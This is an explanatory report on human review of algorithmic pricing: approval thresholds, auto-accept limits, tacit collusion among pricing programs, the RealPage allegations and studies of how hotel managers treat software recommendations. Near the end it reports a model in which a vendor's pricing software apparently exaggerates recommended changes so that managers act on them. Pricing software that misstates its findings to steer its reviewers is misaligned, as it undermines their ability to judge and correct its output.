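# Human review of AI-recommended price increases and market-wide commercial changes

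## How software sets prices and where people can step in

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set prices or to recommend them to a person who then decides. *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025), by Canada's Competition Bureau, includes both uses in the term. Airlines and hotels have long priced this way, and online shops, supermarkets, landlords and food manufacturers have followed. Some keep a person in the process as a safeguard against bad prices.

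How much a reviewer can prevent depends on the problem. One firm may charge a customer a mistaken or unfair price. Prices may also rise gradually across a whole market, even though each increase looks sensible to the person who approved it. A reviewer who reliably catches pricing mistakes may still do nothing to prevent that gradual rise.

### From data to a published price

Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, manages prices for about 600,000 products at a time. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) describes how its software chooses discounts during sales events such as Black Friday. The formulas below are Zalando's, but the example is invented. A pair of shoes has a list price of €100 and currently sells at 40% off, for €60.

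The software starts with the last ten days of sales, stock, page views and discounts, plus the brand, the product category and the calendar. These data can contain errors. In *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale*, Llenas, Salazar-Treviño and colleagues (2026) found that weeks were missing from retailers' records and that recorded prices lagged behind the ones in the shops. They built automatic checks to flag implausible combinations of price and sales volume, because an uncaught error passes into every later step.

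The software then forecasts how many pairs would sell at each possible discount. Zalando's engineers designed their model so that a deeper discount can never lower the forecast. PepsiCo's model instead estimates elasticities, the percentage change in sales that follows a 1% change in price. PepsiCo's analysts expect values between −2.5 and 0, and they check the estimates against that range before the pricing step uses them.

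The optimiser then works out what each discount would earn. Zalando uses two measures. Net merchandise value (NMV) is revenue after returns and sales tax. Long-term profit (LTP) is that revenue minus shipping and return costs, plus the future profit the firm expects from each pair still in stock. For each product the software picks the discount d with the highest value of

LTP(d) + α × NMV(d)

where α is the weight that managers put on revenue now. Suppose that customers return half of all pairs, that sales tax is 25%, that handling costs €5 per pair sold, and that the shop holds 200 pairs, each worth €20 in future profit if it stays in stock.

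| Discount | Price | Forecast sales | NMV | LTP | Score if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €100 | 40 | €1,600 | €5,000 | 5,800 |
| 20% | €80 | 80 | €2,560 | €5,360 | 6,640 |
| 40% | €60 | 140 | €3,360 | €5,260 | 6,940 |

The software recommends €80 when α is zero, which is €20 above today's price, and recommends staying at €60 when α is 0.5. The forecast is the same in both cases, so whether customers face an increase depends on the weight the managers choose.

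At the decision step, Zalando's managers see several sets of discounts, one for each value of α, with the predicted consequences of each. They choose one set for the whole assortment rather than a discount for each shoe. PepsiCo's planners can change a single price and see the predicted effect on volume, revenue and margin across the range. This is feasible because they usually revise everyday prices only once or twice a year and the model covers just over 40 product groups.

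Pricing software can overstate the profit its recommended prices will earn. In a simulation by Birr and colleagues, one forecasting model predicted a profit contribution 15% above the benchmark, which was the result with perfect knowledge of demand. The prices it led to earned 7% less than the benchmark. A second model had almost the same forecast accuracy but predicted a far lower profit, so a manager could not have told from accuracy scores which profit prediction to believe.

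The last step is to publish the price by uploading it to the website or sending it to a digital shelf label. This step used to be expensive. In *Algorithmic Pricing*, Spann, Bertini and colleagues (2024) studied a chain of gift shops in zoos, aquariums and museums. Before the chain installed digital labels, it changed prices only twice a year, partly because of the labour of printing tags.

### Kinds of pricing software

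Rule-based repricing tools follow fixed instructions, such as "match the rival's last price", until a person rewrites them. In the experiment reported in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), participants built such a tool from rules that could keep the last price, set a fixed price, raise or lower the price, or base it on the rival's last price. They also chose what the tool should do when a rule would push the price above the ceiling or below the floor.

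Forecasting and optimising systems, like the one in the shoe example, estimate demand from past sales and then search for the price that best serves a stated goal.

Self-learning algorithms try prices, observe the profit and shift towards the prices that earned more. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) describes the central difficulty as a trade-off between using a price known to work and trying others that might work better. Such an algorithm may never produce a demand forecast that a reviewer could check, and the Competition Bureau warns that the algorithm's reasoning can be hard to follow.

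Language-model agents are the newest kind of pricing software. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, receives a goal in ordinary words, reads sales and competitor data, and uses other software to change the price. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *Your AI is already setting prices*, argue that agents like these act where earlier tools only recommended. Whether an agent acts without approval depends more on how a company deploys it than on the technology, since the company can make it wait for approval like any other program.

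### How common automated pricing is

The best recent figures come from the Bank of England's *This time it's personal* (Lombardelli and Patel, 2026), which reports a survey of more than 1,600 UK firms over the three months to January 2026. Of these firms, 21% used algorithms to adjust prices in response to demand, capacity or competitors' prices, and 31% expected to do so within a year. Hotels are much further along, with about 80% of UK room rates now changing at least once a month, against around 15% in 2005.

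Other figures come from surveys and are less reliable. The consultancy Simon-Kucher, which advises companies on pricing, surveyed more than 2,200 executives in 28 countries. As UA.News reported in *Decodo*, 28% said they used AI for real-time price optimisation and 41% used it to gather market intelligence. Among 71 pricing managers who answered a survey by Spann and colleagues, 67.6% worked for firms that priced at least some products by algorithm. Those managers came largely through a network for pricing professionals, so the share is probably higher than among firms in general. Even with algorithms, about half of those firms changed prices only once a quarter or less often.

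American shops are installing the equipment for dynamic pricing before adopting the practice. Walmart plans to put digital shelf labels in all its US stores, according to the Associated Press in *Consumer Apprehension Grows as U.S. Retailers Adopt AI-Assisted Pricing Tools* (2026). Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, says the company does not use the labels to raise prices based on the time of day, the weather or who is shopping.

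These surveys count firms by how they calculate prices. They leave open who, if anyone, signs off on the result.

### Five ways to divide the decision

Go back to the shoe at €60, with a price recommendation of €80.

When a manager must approve every price change, the shoe stays at €60 until the manager agrees to the increase, even if the manager is on holiday. PepsiCo's base pricing comes close to this.

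With an approval threshold, a person reviews only changes above a set size. If the firm sets the threshold at 10%, an auto-accept setting raises the price of a €60 shoe to €63 without review, while a rise to €80 waits for a decision. Which changes a person sees depends on the threshold's level and on whether it applies to each change or to the total over a month. If it applies to each change, four successive rises of 5% would take the shoe to almost €73 without review.

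A firm can also let the software change prices by default and allow managers to override it. If the software raises the shoe's price from €60 to €80 tonight, a manager who disagrees can change it back. Managers can alter any price under this system, as they can when every change needs their approval. But if the manager does nothing, the customer pays €80 instead of the €60 they would pay if the increase needed approval.

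With preset limits and later review, the software changes prices within those limits, and nobody checks a price before it takes effect. If the firm allows a rise of at most 15% a week, the shoe goes to €69 this week, €79.35 the next and €80 in the third. A limit on each step slows an increase, but only a ceiling on the price stops it. A manager may read a summary at the end of the month, after people have bought the shoes at the higher prices.

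The gift-shop chain's managers set limits of this kind. They capped prices, restricted how often prices could change and limited the gap between similar products, so that the software could not charge $10 for a plush raccoon and $90 for a plush penguin. They described this as keeping a "human in the loop", a phrase that covers very different amounts of human attention, although the limits themselves do not require anyone to review individual prices.

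Price limits may exist for the seller's benefit rather than the customer's. Ikeda (2024), in *Interpretable Price Bounds Estimation with Shape Constraints in Price Optimization*, notes that the people who set prices remain responsible for them and may distrust suggestions far from their own earlier prices, so a system has to stay within a range they will accept. *Estimating profitable price bounds for prescriptive price optimization* (2025) calculates the bounds statistically, with the seller's revenue as the goal.

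Under full delegation, the software sets each price and no one is assigned to check it, so the shoe goes to €80 without review. The experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) included a strict version, in which participants who adopted the algorithm handed over every pricing decision for a whole series of rounds. Even under full delegation, someone chose the software and its goal. The UK's competition regulator, the CMA, expects businesses to understand the technology that shapes their commercial decisions (*AI and collusion frontiers opportunities and challenges*, 2026).

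A single industry or firm may use several of these at once. In 2024, Italy's competition authority examined airline pricing on routes to Sicily and Sardinia and found that most tools still ran on rules and human control, according to the OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025).

### A bad price and a rising market

Some pricing harms involve only one firm. A misplaced decimal point may list a shoe at €800, or a seller may deliberately and unfairly use personal data to charge each customer the most they will pay. A reviewer inside the firm is fairly well placed to notice these problems because they can see its costs, past prices and complaints. Slower damage is harder to spot. Candelon and colleagues describe a fashion platform whose software made 17,000 pricing decisions a day and raised margins by 8% in 21 days, but three months later sales were down 40%.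 They don't name the company or provide a comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the fall the prices caused. Checking one price at a time would probably miss this kind of failure.

The other harm needs at least two sellers. Two shops on one street might sell the same shoe, which costs each of them €50 a pair. If one charges €80, the other can charge €79 and take most of its customers. The first can then drop to €78, and the undercutting continues. In the simplest economic model, where every buyer goes to the cheaper shop, it stops only when the price reaches the €50 cost. Real shops differ in location and service and keep some customers even when they are slightly more expensive, so the undercutting might stop at €60. That would be the competitive price, the price that results when sellers compete without coordinating. A price held above it is supra-competitive.

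Now suppose both shops charge €80 and share 100 customers a week. Each earns €1,500 a week, compared with €500 at the competitive price if the number of customers stays the same. Either could earn much more for a week by cutting its price to €79. But if each expects the other to match the cut at once and stay low afterwards, both may keep charging €80. This is tacit collusion, in which the shops keep prices up by reacting to one another, with no agreement and perhaps without ever having spoken. Whether it pays depends partly on how many sellers there are and how quickly they respond.

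For example, two competing shops might sell the same shoe for €60, with a manager in each reviewing the software's price recommendations. Each week, one shop's software, taking turns with the other's, recommends a price €2 above the rival's. The manager sees a small gap and a higher margin, and approves. After ten weeks, the shoe costs €78 in one shop and €80 in the other. No single approval looks like an error, because both managers judged each increase against the rival's price, which was also rising.

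Something like this may have happened at German petrol stations. A 2024 study by Assad and others, cited by Bichler and colleagues, found that margins rose 28% in local markets with two stations after both adopted pricing software. Margins did not change at stations with no local rival. If the software had raised margins by estimating demand better, those stations should have gained too, so the rise more likely came from how the two programs responded to each other. How far this extends to other markets is disputed. Lombardelli and Patel think algorithmic collusion is still rare, and note that UK hotel prices, which change often, have risen since 2005 roughly in line with those of services whose prices change less often.

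A change is market-wide when it affects most buyers or sellers in a market at about the same time. Such a change is not necessarily harmful. If leather becomes more expensive, every shoe shop will raise its prices, as expected in a competitive market. Prices can also rise together because sellers' programs follow one another's prices, or because sellers use the same pricing software, as landlords did when they took rent recommendations from RealPage. A single decision can also change prices across a market, as when a marketplace raises the fee it charges every seller, or when Uber's software, rather than the drivers, sets the fare. Telling these causes apart requires comparing prices with costs across several firms, but a reviewer who works for one firm normally has only that firm's costs.

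## Which price changes go to a person, and how approval thresholds work

A firm like Zalando, with 600,000 products, can't have a person review every price change. It has to decide which changes are worth reviewing, then turn that decision into thresholds and limits that the software can apply.

### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewing a price change pays when

p × L × d > c + w

where p is the chance that the new price is wrong, L is the loss if it takes effect, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake, c is the cost of the review and w is the cost of the delay. This rule is a simplified illustration rather than an industry standard, and the numbers that follow are invented.

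Suppose the software recommends raising the price of a €60 item by €2.40, or 4%. The shop sells 10,000 of them a week, at a steady pace day and night, and would sell just as many at the higher price. If the increase is wrong, a week passes before anyone corrects it, and customers overpay by €24,000. If 5% of such recommendations are wrong and the reviewer catches half of those, a review saves customers €600 on average (0.05 × €24,000 × 0.5).

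The review costs €20, and waiting for it costs the shop another €2.40 for each item it sells at the old price. An hour's delay covers about 60 sales and costs €143, so the total cost is €163 and the review is well worth it. A day's delay costs €3,429, more than five times what the review saves. The break-even point is about four hours. These figures slightly overstate the cost of waiting, because the shop loses nothing by delaying an increase that was wrong. The same increase is therefore worth reviewing at a firm whose managers answer within the hour, but not at one where requests wait until the next morning.

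That calculation counts both the customers' overpayment and the shop's lost revenue. A shop that counts only its own money has no financial reason to pay for a review, however quick, because with sales fixed, a wrong increase earns it an extra €24,000. Refunds, lost customers and fines would have to exceed that €24,000 by about €6,500 before even an hour's delay was worthwhile. Customers benefit from the delay because they keep paying the old price, whether or not the increase is justified.

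| Whose money counts | Average saving from review | Cost with an hour's delay | Cost with a day's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' and the shop's, as above | €600 | €163 | €3,449 |
| Only the shop's | None | €163 | €3,449 |
| Only customers', plus the reviewer's time | €600 | €20 | €20 |

If sales stay fixed, the €24,000 only moves from customers to the shop, so society as a whole loses nothing. The reason for review is then either that the wrong price is unfair to the people who overpay, or that in reality some customers would stop buying at that price.

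### Signals that a change needs a person

The most familiar trigger for human review is the size of the price change. Hospitality Net's *AI Tools in Revenue Management Are Co-Pilots, Not Autopilots*, an article by a hotel-technology consultant, recommends that a named revenue manager check the data behind any room-rate change above a threshold such as £20 or 5%. If exceeding either figure is enough, the 5% threshold applies to rooms under £400 a night and the £20 threshold to more expensive ones.

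A large change makes L larger and may also indicate an error. But a percentage threshold doesn't account for how many people pay. A 5% threshold would let through the €2.40 increase, which could cost customers €24,000 a week, but would stop a €12 increase on another €60 item that sells twice a week and could cost customers at most €24 a week. Multiplying the price change by expected weekly sales would rank these two correctly, and pricing software that forecasts demand already has the sales figure.

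The number of customers affected also matters because a faulty rule can raise a thousand prices by 1% each without any single change looking large or giving any one customer much reason to complain. To catch this, a firm needs a threshold for the combined effect of all the day's changes as well as one for each item.

Necessities such as housing should have a lower approval threshold because customers cannot easily go without them. *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), the US Department of Justice's antitrust complaint against a maker of rent-setting software and several large landlords, says that 12.1 million American households spent more than half their income on rent in 2022 and that the number of renters changes relatively little when rents rise. This weak response makes pricing mistakes harder for the seller to notice. If a shop overprices a gadget, sales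 drop and someone asks why, but a landlord who overprices a flat may see few signs of trouble. Sales data don't label necessities, so a supermarket would have to draw up its own list.

L also grows with the time a wrong price stays in force. A web shop can correct a price in minutes, but a tenant who signs a twelve-month lease at a rent $100 too high pays $1,200 extra. When a price is easy to reverse, the firm may do better to publish first and review afterwards. Reviewing the €2.40 increase a day after it takes effect still prevents six-sevenths of the overpayment, worth €514 on average, and the shop loses no revenue by waiting. After the €20 cost of the review, the net benefit is €494, compared with €437 for approval in advance with an hour's delay. With the later review, the first day's customers still overpay unless the shop refunds them. A mistake in a lease is much harder to undo, so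 the review should come before the tenant signs.

Unusual input data affect p, the chance that a recommendation is wrong, rather than L. If review would delay the €2.40 increase by an hour, the increase is worth reviewing only when its chance of being wrong exceeds about 1.4%. A warning that separates recommendations with a 10% chance of error from those with a 1% chance would therefore be very useful. Software can give this warning when data are old, missing or far outside their normal range.

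It cannot do so when the data look normal but the market has changed. Hospitality Net describes a 280-room hotel where the software recommended cutting weekend rates by £35. A city-wide conference had been added to the calendar two days earlier, after the model's last data refresh. The revenue manager accepted the cut without checking competitors, group bookings or the usual pattern of late corporate bookings. By Friday morning two rival hotels had raised their prices, and the weekend closed well below the expected pace. If the hotel had filled every room for two nights at the lower rate, the cut would have cost it £19,600.

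The £35 cut was well above the article's suggested threshold of £20, but a threshold alone would not have helped, because a manager saw the change and approved it. The weakness was in d, the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake. The manager would have been more likely to catch it if the request had shown the age of the data and included a prompt to check local events.

Most firms will not know p or d when they start. The same article advises running new software in an advisory mode and letting it change prices only after its recommendations have a good record. A firm could use that period to count how many recommendations were wrong and how many of those its reviewers caught.

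### Increases and cuts

The main argument for giving price increases a lower approval threshold than cuts is that sellers already have an incentive to catch mistaken cuts, while customers, who bear the cost of mistaken increases, can't see the data behind them. If a shop mistakenly sells a €60 item for €50, it loses €10 on every sale and has good reason to find out why. If it mistakenly charges €70 and customers keep buying, the shop gains €10 per sale at their expense.

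The examples that vendors and practitioners choose tend to involve price cuts instead, as in the hotel story. Omnia's *Price Approval Flow*, a guide to the vendor's approval tool, gives the example of a pricing rule that needs approval only if matching a competitor would lower the price by more than 5%. Such a rule makes sense for a retailer that wants to protect its margin.

RealPage's software favoured increases more directly, according to the Department of Justice. It could recommend a rent above the range it calculated from competing properties, but not below it. A feature called the governor compared the best price for the day with the previous day's. The software recommended the new price if it would bring in more revenue and the recent average if it would bring in less, even when a cut was the better choice for that day. The complaint does mention a 5% cap on increases that applied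 in some circumstances.

Treating both directions alike would not be neutral either, because a delay on every cut slows the undercutting that brings prices down.

A serious objection to treating increases strictly is that sellers may respond by starting with higher prices. Germany has tried an extreme version of strict treatment, under which petrol stations, since 1 April 2026, may raise prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time. Denter (2026), in *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation*, modelled how such a rule affects a station with no rivals. The station sets one price at noon and another in the evening, and the second cannot be higher than the first. It knows whether current demand is high or low when it sets each price, but at noon it doesn't know what evening demand will be.

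For example, suppose fuel costs the station nothing, and drivers buy 60 units minus the price in a quiet period and 90 minus the price in a busy one. Without the rule, the station charges the most profitable price in each period, which is 30 when it is quiet and 45 when it is busy. With the rule, charging 30 at a quiet noon would keep the price at 30 or below all evening. If a busy evening is as likely as a quiet one, the station earns the most on average by charging 35 at noon, then 35 in a busy evening or 30 in a quiet one. The average price is 33.75 with or without the rule, but drivers are better off with it because they pay less when they want to buy most.

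In Denter's model, the rule raises average prices only if demand is far higher in busy periods than in quiet ones and a busy period is likely enough. The station then charges the busy-period price from the start. That price is so high that nobody buys in the quiet period, which is hard to imagine at a real petrol station. The model shows that stations can have an incentive to start with a high price, but this result is a weak basis for predicting higher prices.

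The early evidence from Germany is nevertheless unfavourable. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared margins at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the rule began. The margin is the pump price without taxes and fees, minus the wholesale price. The petrol margin rose by about 6 cents a litre, while the change for diesel was too uncertain to count as an effect. The increase was largest at the start and then faded. The rule may not explain the whole rise, because it applied to every station at once, which left no comparison group, and the Iran War was disrupting fuel prices at the same time.

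The rule did make prices more predictable. Jung and colleagues found that seven or eight price peaks a day had become one, and that drivers could save by filling up in the late morning. The government's first evaluation, reported in Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, also found that prices were steadier over the day but probably not lower. In September, according to ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026), prices had still not fallen as hoped, and the question of abolishing the rule had reached the Bundesrat, which represents the German states.

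Evidence on the effects of a similar rule in Austria is mixed. Denter summarises one study that estimated the Austrian rule had lowered prices, especially for petrol, and a laboratory experiment that found such a rule tended to raise prices and profits.

Requiring approval for price increases restricts a seller much less than banning them. A seller who can get an increase approved within an hour has little reason to keep prices high just in case, although the incentive grows if reviewers are slow or often refuse. A firm can reduce that incentive by letting the software reverse a recent cut without approval. If an item drops from €60 to €54 for a quiet weekend, the software could return it to €60 on Monday, and only a rise above €60 would need a person's approval.

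Sellers can also object that many increases only pass on higher costs, and that they lose money every hour these increases wait for approval. The decision rule allows a higher threshold for an increase that matches a supplier's new invoice, because it is less likely to be wrong than one with no visible cause. With those two exceptions, and reviewers who answer quickly, stricter review of increases is a reasonable way to protect customers from one seller's mistakes, though a seller that counts only its own money has little reason to adopt it.

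### Daily and weekly limits

Auto-accept settings apply the threshold by accepting price changes within set limits. The Department of Justice alleges that RealPage's default settings accepted changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week. Landlords could change these limits, turn the function off, or leave it on with limits of 0% so that it accepted no changes. RealPage allegedly encouraged the 0% setting as a first step towards wider limits.

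The daily and weekly default limits apply together. If the software recommends the largest permitted increase every day, a rent of $2,000 rises by 3% on the first day and 3% on the second, for a total of 6.1%. The weekly limit then allows only another 1.8% on the third day, and the rent cannot rise again until the following week.

Over four weeks, increases of 8% multiply the rent by 1.08 four times, or 1.36 in all:

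| Time | Rent | Total increase |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $2,000 | – |
| After 1 week | $2,160 | 8% |
| After 2 weeks | $2,333 | 17% |
| After 3 weeks | $2,519 | 26% |
| After 4 weeks | $2,721 | 36% |

These figures show how far an asking rent could rise under the limits without a person deciding, not how far rents actually rose. To prevent such a climb, a firm also needs a cumulative limit. If the software could add no more than 10% in any four weeks, the rent could still reach $2,160 in the first week, but a person would have to review it before it passed $2,200.

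Partial auto-accept also weakens the threshold, because when a recommendation exceeds the limit, the software makes as much of the change as the limit permits instead of holding the whole change for a person to review. In the Department of Justice's example, the daily limit is 4% and the software recommends a 5% increase, so the price rises by 4%.

If the software recommends raising a $2,000 rent to $2,100, the partial setting raises it to $2,080. If the software recommends $2,100 again the next day, the remaining increase is less than 1% and goes through automatically. The full 5% increase takes effect in two days without anyone deciding on it, so the limit slows the increase instead of sending it to a person.

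These percentages need a reference price, and the choice of reference price matters as much as the percentage. If the software measures each increase from yesterday's price, every increase raises the base for the next one. If it measures from the last price a person approved, a 10% threshold on a $2,000 rent triggers human review at $2,200, no matter how many small steps lead there.

Weekly limits raise a similar question, since a week can mean any seven consecutive days or a calendar week that starts each Monday. With a calendar week, the software could raise a price by 8% between Friday and Sunday and another 8% between Monday and Wednesday without breaking a 3% daily limit, a total increase of almost 17% in six days.

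A firm could also use a rival's price as the reference. This helps the firm notice when its own price is out of line with the market, but it did not stop prices from climbing at the two shoe shops described earlier. A reference based on each shop's own costs would have exposed the widening margin.

### Batches and unanswered requests

Omnia organises pricing rules in a decision tree, where each branch covers part of the range, such as dishwashers. A retailer can set one approval threshold for a whole branch or a separate one for each rule. In Omnia's example, the rule that flags cuts of more than 5% appears alongside one that matches the only relevant competitor in the market. The matching rule always needs approval, which Omnia says is to avoid matching that competitor unnecessarily. A third rule leaves the price unchanged when there are no competitors, and runs without review. Once a change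 crosses a threshold, the reviewer may see it alone or in a long list.

The flagged prices then go to a list where staff can approve, reject or edit them, one by one or in bulk. Infor's *Product enhancements*, the release notes for a retail pricing system, describes updates that make it faster to approve more than 15,000 price changes at once. A reviewer who spent an hour on a batch of that size would have about a quarter of a second for each price.

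Bulk approval makes c tiny for each item, but it also makes d tiny if a mistake affects only one item. Bulk approval works better for mistakes that affect the whole batch. If prices rise by 6% on average while costs have not changed, a summary of the batch will show this more clearly than any single line. A sensible compromise is to show the reviewer the average change first, then list separately the few items with the most money at stake.

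With Oracle's *Price Approval Workflow*, a new price does not appear on orders until all the designated approvers have agreed, so the old price stays in place if any of them fails to answer. Each extra approver makes a delay more likely. If three people each have a 90% chance of answering within a day, independently of one another, the chance that all three do is only 73%. Omnia's tool can add a further wait, because an approved price takes effect only when the next scheduled report runs or someone starts one by hand. Reviewing the €2.40 increase stops being worthwhile after about four hours, so delays like these could determine whether to review it at all.

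A firm can instead pass an unanswered request to a deputy, cancel it, or let the price take effect after a deadline. Under the last option, silence counts as consent, and the review becomes only a chance to object. Keeping the old price protects customers from an unreviewed increase but also denies them an unreviewed cut. A firm that wanted to favour its customers would let unanswered increases lapse and put unanswered cuts into effect, with a price floor to catch large errors such as a missing digit.

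A manager who approves a price on Friday that the software calculated on Monday is relying on Monday's data, which is how the hotel lost its conference weekend. If a price has waited too long for approval, the software should recalculate it and request approval again if it has changed.

### When a human-set limit improves the software's price

Price limits can correct the software as well as slow it down. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, Chen, Hu and Li (2022) worked out mathematically when a limit leads to a better price, meaning one that earns the seller more. In their opening example, software recommends $5.10 for a gallon of petrol, but the station manager caps the price at $5.00 because a station around the corner charges $4.80. The final price is therefore $5.00.

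The cap matters only when the recommendation exceeds it. A cap above the most profitable price can only help, because every recommendation it cuts off was too high. A cap below that price also cuts off good recommendations. A manager can avoid this by setting a very high cap, but it will then rarely have any effect. The ideal cap would equal the most profitable price, which the manager doesn't know and the software can only estimate.

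When software learns well from good data, a human-set limit usually brings no benefit, because the software's errors shrink as data accumulate and the manager's do not. One of the paper's formulas shows how quickly the manager's margin for error shrinks. Suppose the software estimates the best price by averaging past observations that are typically off by 40 cents. With 50 observations, a cap up to 4 cents too low is still certain to improve the result on average. With 5,000 observations, that margin is only 0.4 cents, and few managers know their market that precisely.

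*'Don't fire the humans.' Why people are still needed through AI's boom*, a Rotman Insights Hub article, summarizes the research more optimistically, saying that profits are highest when people and software work together. The mathematics supports this only where the software has a flaw that more data will not fix.

Faulty records can cause such a flaw. If one record in ten is €20 too high, the software's estimate ends up €2 too high, however many records it has. A manager's cap then improves the estimate as long as it is no more than €2 below the highest value that could be correct, and this margin grows as the data gets worse.

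Software can also assume the wrong relationship between price and sales. Chen and colleagues suggest finding the price that earned the most in past trials and confining the software to the range between the trial prices on either side. In their illustration, sales fall along a curve as the price rises, but the software fits a straight line and recommends a price of about 5, when the most profitable price is 4. The best price in the trials was also 5, so the limits are 4 and 6. Limits this wide catch only bigger mistakes, so the recommendation goes through unchanged and loses roughly 5% of the possible profit.

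In the Rotman article, Chen gives a simpler case. A manager believes that a price should rise by 3% to 7%, the software recommends 10%, and the firm settles on 7%. The calculation is the same as in partial auto-accept, but this limit is based on the manager's view of what the price should be. A vendor's default of 3% a day for all its clients is not based on knowledge of the local market. Chen's theory gives no reason to expect this default to improve a price, although it may give people time to notice a bad one.

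The remaining flaw arises when the software has no data on competitors. Suppose two shops have no costs, and each sells 120 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. If each shop sets its most profitable price given what the other charges, both charge €40. If they set prices together to maximize their combined profit, both charge €60. Now suppose that their prices have always moved together and that the software has only its own shop's data. The data show that the shop loses few customers when it raises its price, but not that the rival raised its price at the same time. The software therefore recommends €60, the price that the two shops would choose together.

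A manager who checks the rival's price can correct this. If the rival charges €45, a price of €60 brings in €2,700, while matching the rival brings in €3,375 and customers pay less. Chen's rule of thumb in the Rotman Insights Hub article is to use the software's price when it is below the market average, and the market price otherwise. But the correction depends on the rival charging less. If the rival uses similar software and also charges €60, both managers will see that the recommendation matches the market and leave the price at €60.

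## What reviewers do with recommended prices

A review does little good if the reviewer rarely catches mistakes, and a firm's written procedures don't show how often reviewers catch them. The best evidence comes from hotels, fashion retailers and a pharmacy chain, where researchers compared the prices managers chose with those that software or head office would have set. Most of these studies use the seller's revenue or profit to measure success, so a manager's decision can count as a success because customers paid more.

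### Hotels: copying a price or leaving it alone

Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, followed nine hotels that received price recommendations from a European revenue management company. The hotels were family-run, with about 50 rooms each, and pricing took up only a small part of a manager's week. The data cover about 14 months and contain almost six million daily observations, each pairing the recommended and actual prices for one kind of room on one arrival date.

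Managers who logged in saw the two prices side by side. They could accept the recommendation with one click, or open another screen and type in a different price. If they did nothing, the old price stayed in effect.

Managers usually left the price alone when the recommendation changed. Recommendations changed about once a week, but managers changed a price only once every 35 days on average. When they did change a price, they usually copied the recommendation exactly. They did so in 84% of price changes in the main sample of two million observations, and in 95% when the recommendation had moved by more than 10%. That sample includes only cases where the previous price had matched the software's, so it leaves out managers who had already set a different price. In the full data, the figures were 66.5% and 86%.

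The 84% is a share of price changes, not of recommendations. There were about five new recommendations for every price change, so managers copied only about 17% of recommendations, or 13% at the full sample's rate. These figures are rough, since a manager who skips four recommendations and copies the fifth may still end up charging what the software recommends. But the same managers could truthfully claim to follow the software most of the time or to ignore most of its advice, and the acceptance rates in the RealPage case need to be read with the same care.

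Managers responded more often to large recommended changes. The chance that a manager would change a price on a given day was below 1% if the recommendation had not moved since the last price change, and above 11% if it had moved by 10%. When managers acted on a change, they were also more likely to copy it if it was large, although under most economic theories of advice, people would trust extreme advice less. They copied increases and cuts almost equally often, so there is no sign that they checked increases more carefully.

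A manager who checks a recommended price for ten minutes and agrees with it leaves the same record as one who accepts it without looking, so copying the recommendation does not prove carelessness.

### Why software might exaggerate

Garcia and colleagues explain this behaviour with a model in which a manager's attention is costly. The best price for a room depends on three pieces of information. The software has one of them, drawn from bookings, weather, local events and competitors' prices. The manager can recall another with a little thought, for instance that the hotel's chef is on leave. The last takes real work to find out. The manager then decides in steps:

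1. The manager sees the current price and the recommendation, and either leaves the price alone or spends some attention on it.
2. A manager who pays attention remembers what they know about that room and date. They can now copy the recommendation or keep thinking.
3. Further thought costs more time, but it supplies the remaining information and lets the manager set any price.

Managers have less attention to spare on some days than on others. The loss from a wrong price grows with the square of the error, so being €10 off costs four times as much as being €5 off. On a quiet day a manager may look into a small gap between the two prices. On a busy day only a large gap seems worth looking into, and the manager has no time for the third step. Busy managers therefore look into only large recommendations and have little time to examine them, which is why the model predicts more copying when recommendations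 are large.

The revenue management company doesn't bear this cost. It charges hotels a fixed fee and advertises the revenue it has gained for its clients, so it wants managers to update prices more often than they find worthwhile. It can push them to act by exaggerating the gap.

Suppose a room is priced at €100 and the software's data indicate that the best price is €106. If the loss is the square of the gap between the two, leaving the price alone means a loss of 36. The attention needed to act on a recommendation is equivalent to a loss of 40 for the manager today, so an honest recommendation of €106 has no effect. If the software recommends €107.20 instead and the manager believes it, the loss from inaction appears to be about 52, and the manager accepts the recommendation. The price ends up €1.20 too high, a loss of only 1.44.

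Managers who know about the exaggeration will read €107.20 as €106 and still leave the price alone. But the company can't gain by returning to honest recommendations on its own, because managers used to discounting them would read €106 as €105 and be even less likely to act. So the exaggeration persists although it no longer misleads anyone, and whenever a manager copies a recommendation, the price moves too far.

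In the model's notation, the software recommends a change of

r = x / λ

where x is the change that its data support. Garcia and colleagues estimate λ at 0.83 for the nine hotels together, which means that recommendations exaggerate the change by a factor of about 1.2. The factor ranged from less than 1.1 at one hotel to at least 1.5 at another. The exaggeration applies to increases and cuts alike, so it doesn't raise prices on average.

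The researchers never saw the algorithm, and inferred the exaggeration from what managers did. When managers typed in their own price, a 10% change in the recommendation was associated with a change of only about 7.3% in their price. Taken alone, that would suggest the algorithm exaggerated by a factor of almost 1.4. The model gives a lower figure because managers make the effort to set their own price mainly when what they know contradicts the software. Garcia and colleagues rejected several other explanations that did not reproduce the managers' behaviour, but the estimate still depends on the model being right.

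They then used the model to calculate how each hotel would do if the software set every price. Compared with never changing prices, the existing arrangement reduced the losses from mispricing by only 1% to 3%. Letting the software set every price would have reduced them by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. About four-fifths of the gain would come from changing prices more often. The rest would come equally from no longer exaggerating the recommendations and from processing information without effort.

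The software would have achieved this with less information than the managers could have gathered. Its data accounted for an estimated 4% to 36% of the variation in the best price. The managers could in principle have found out the rest, but they seldom did because it took too long.

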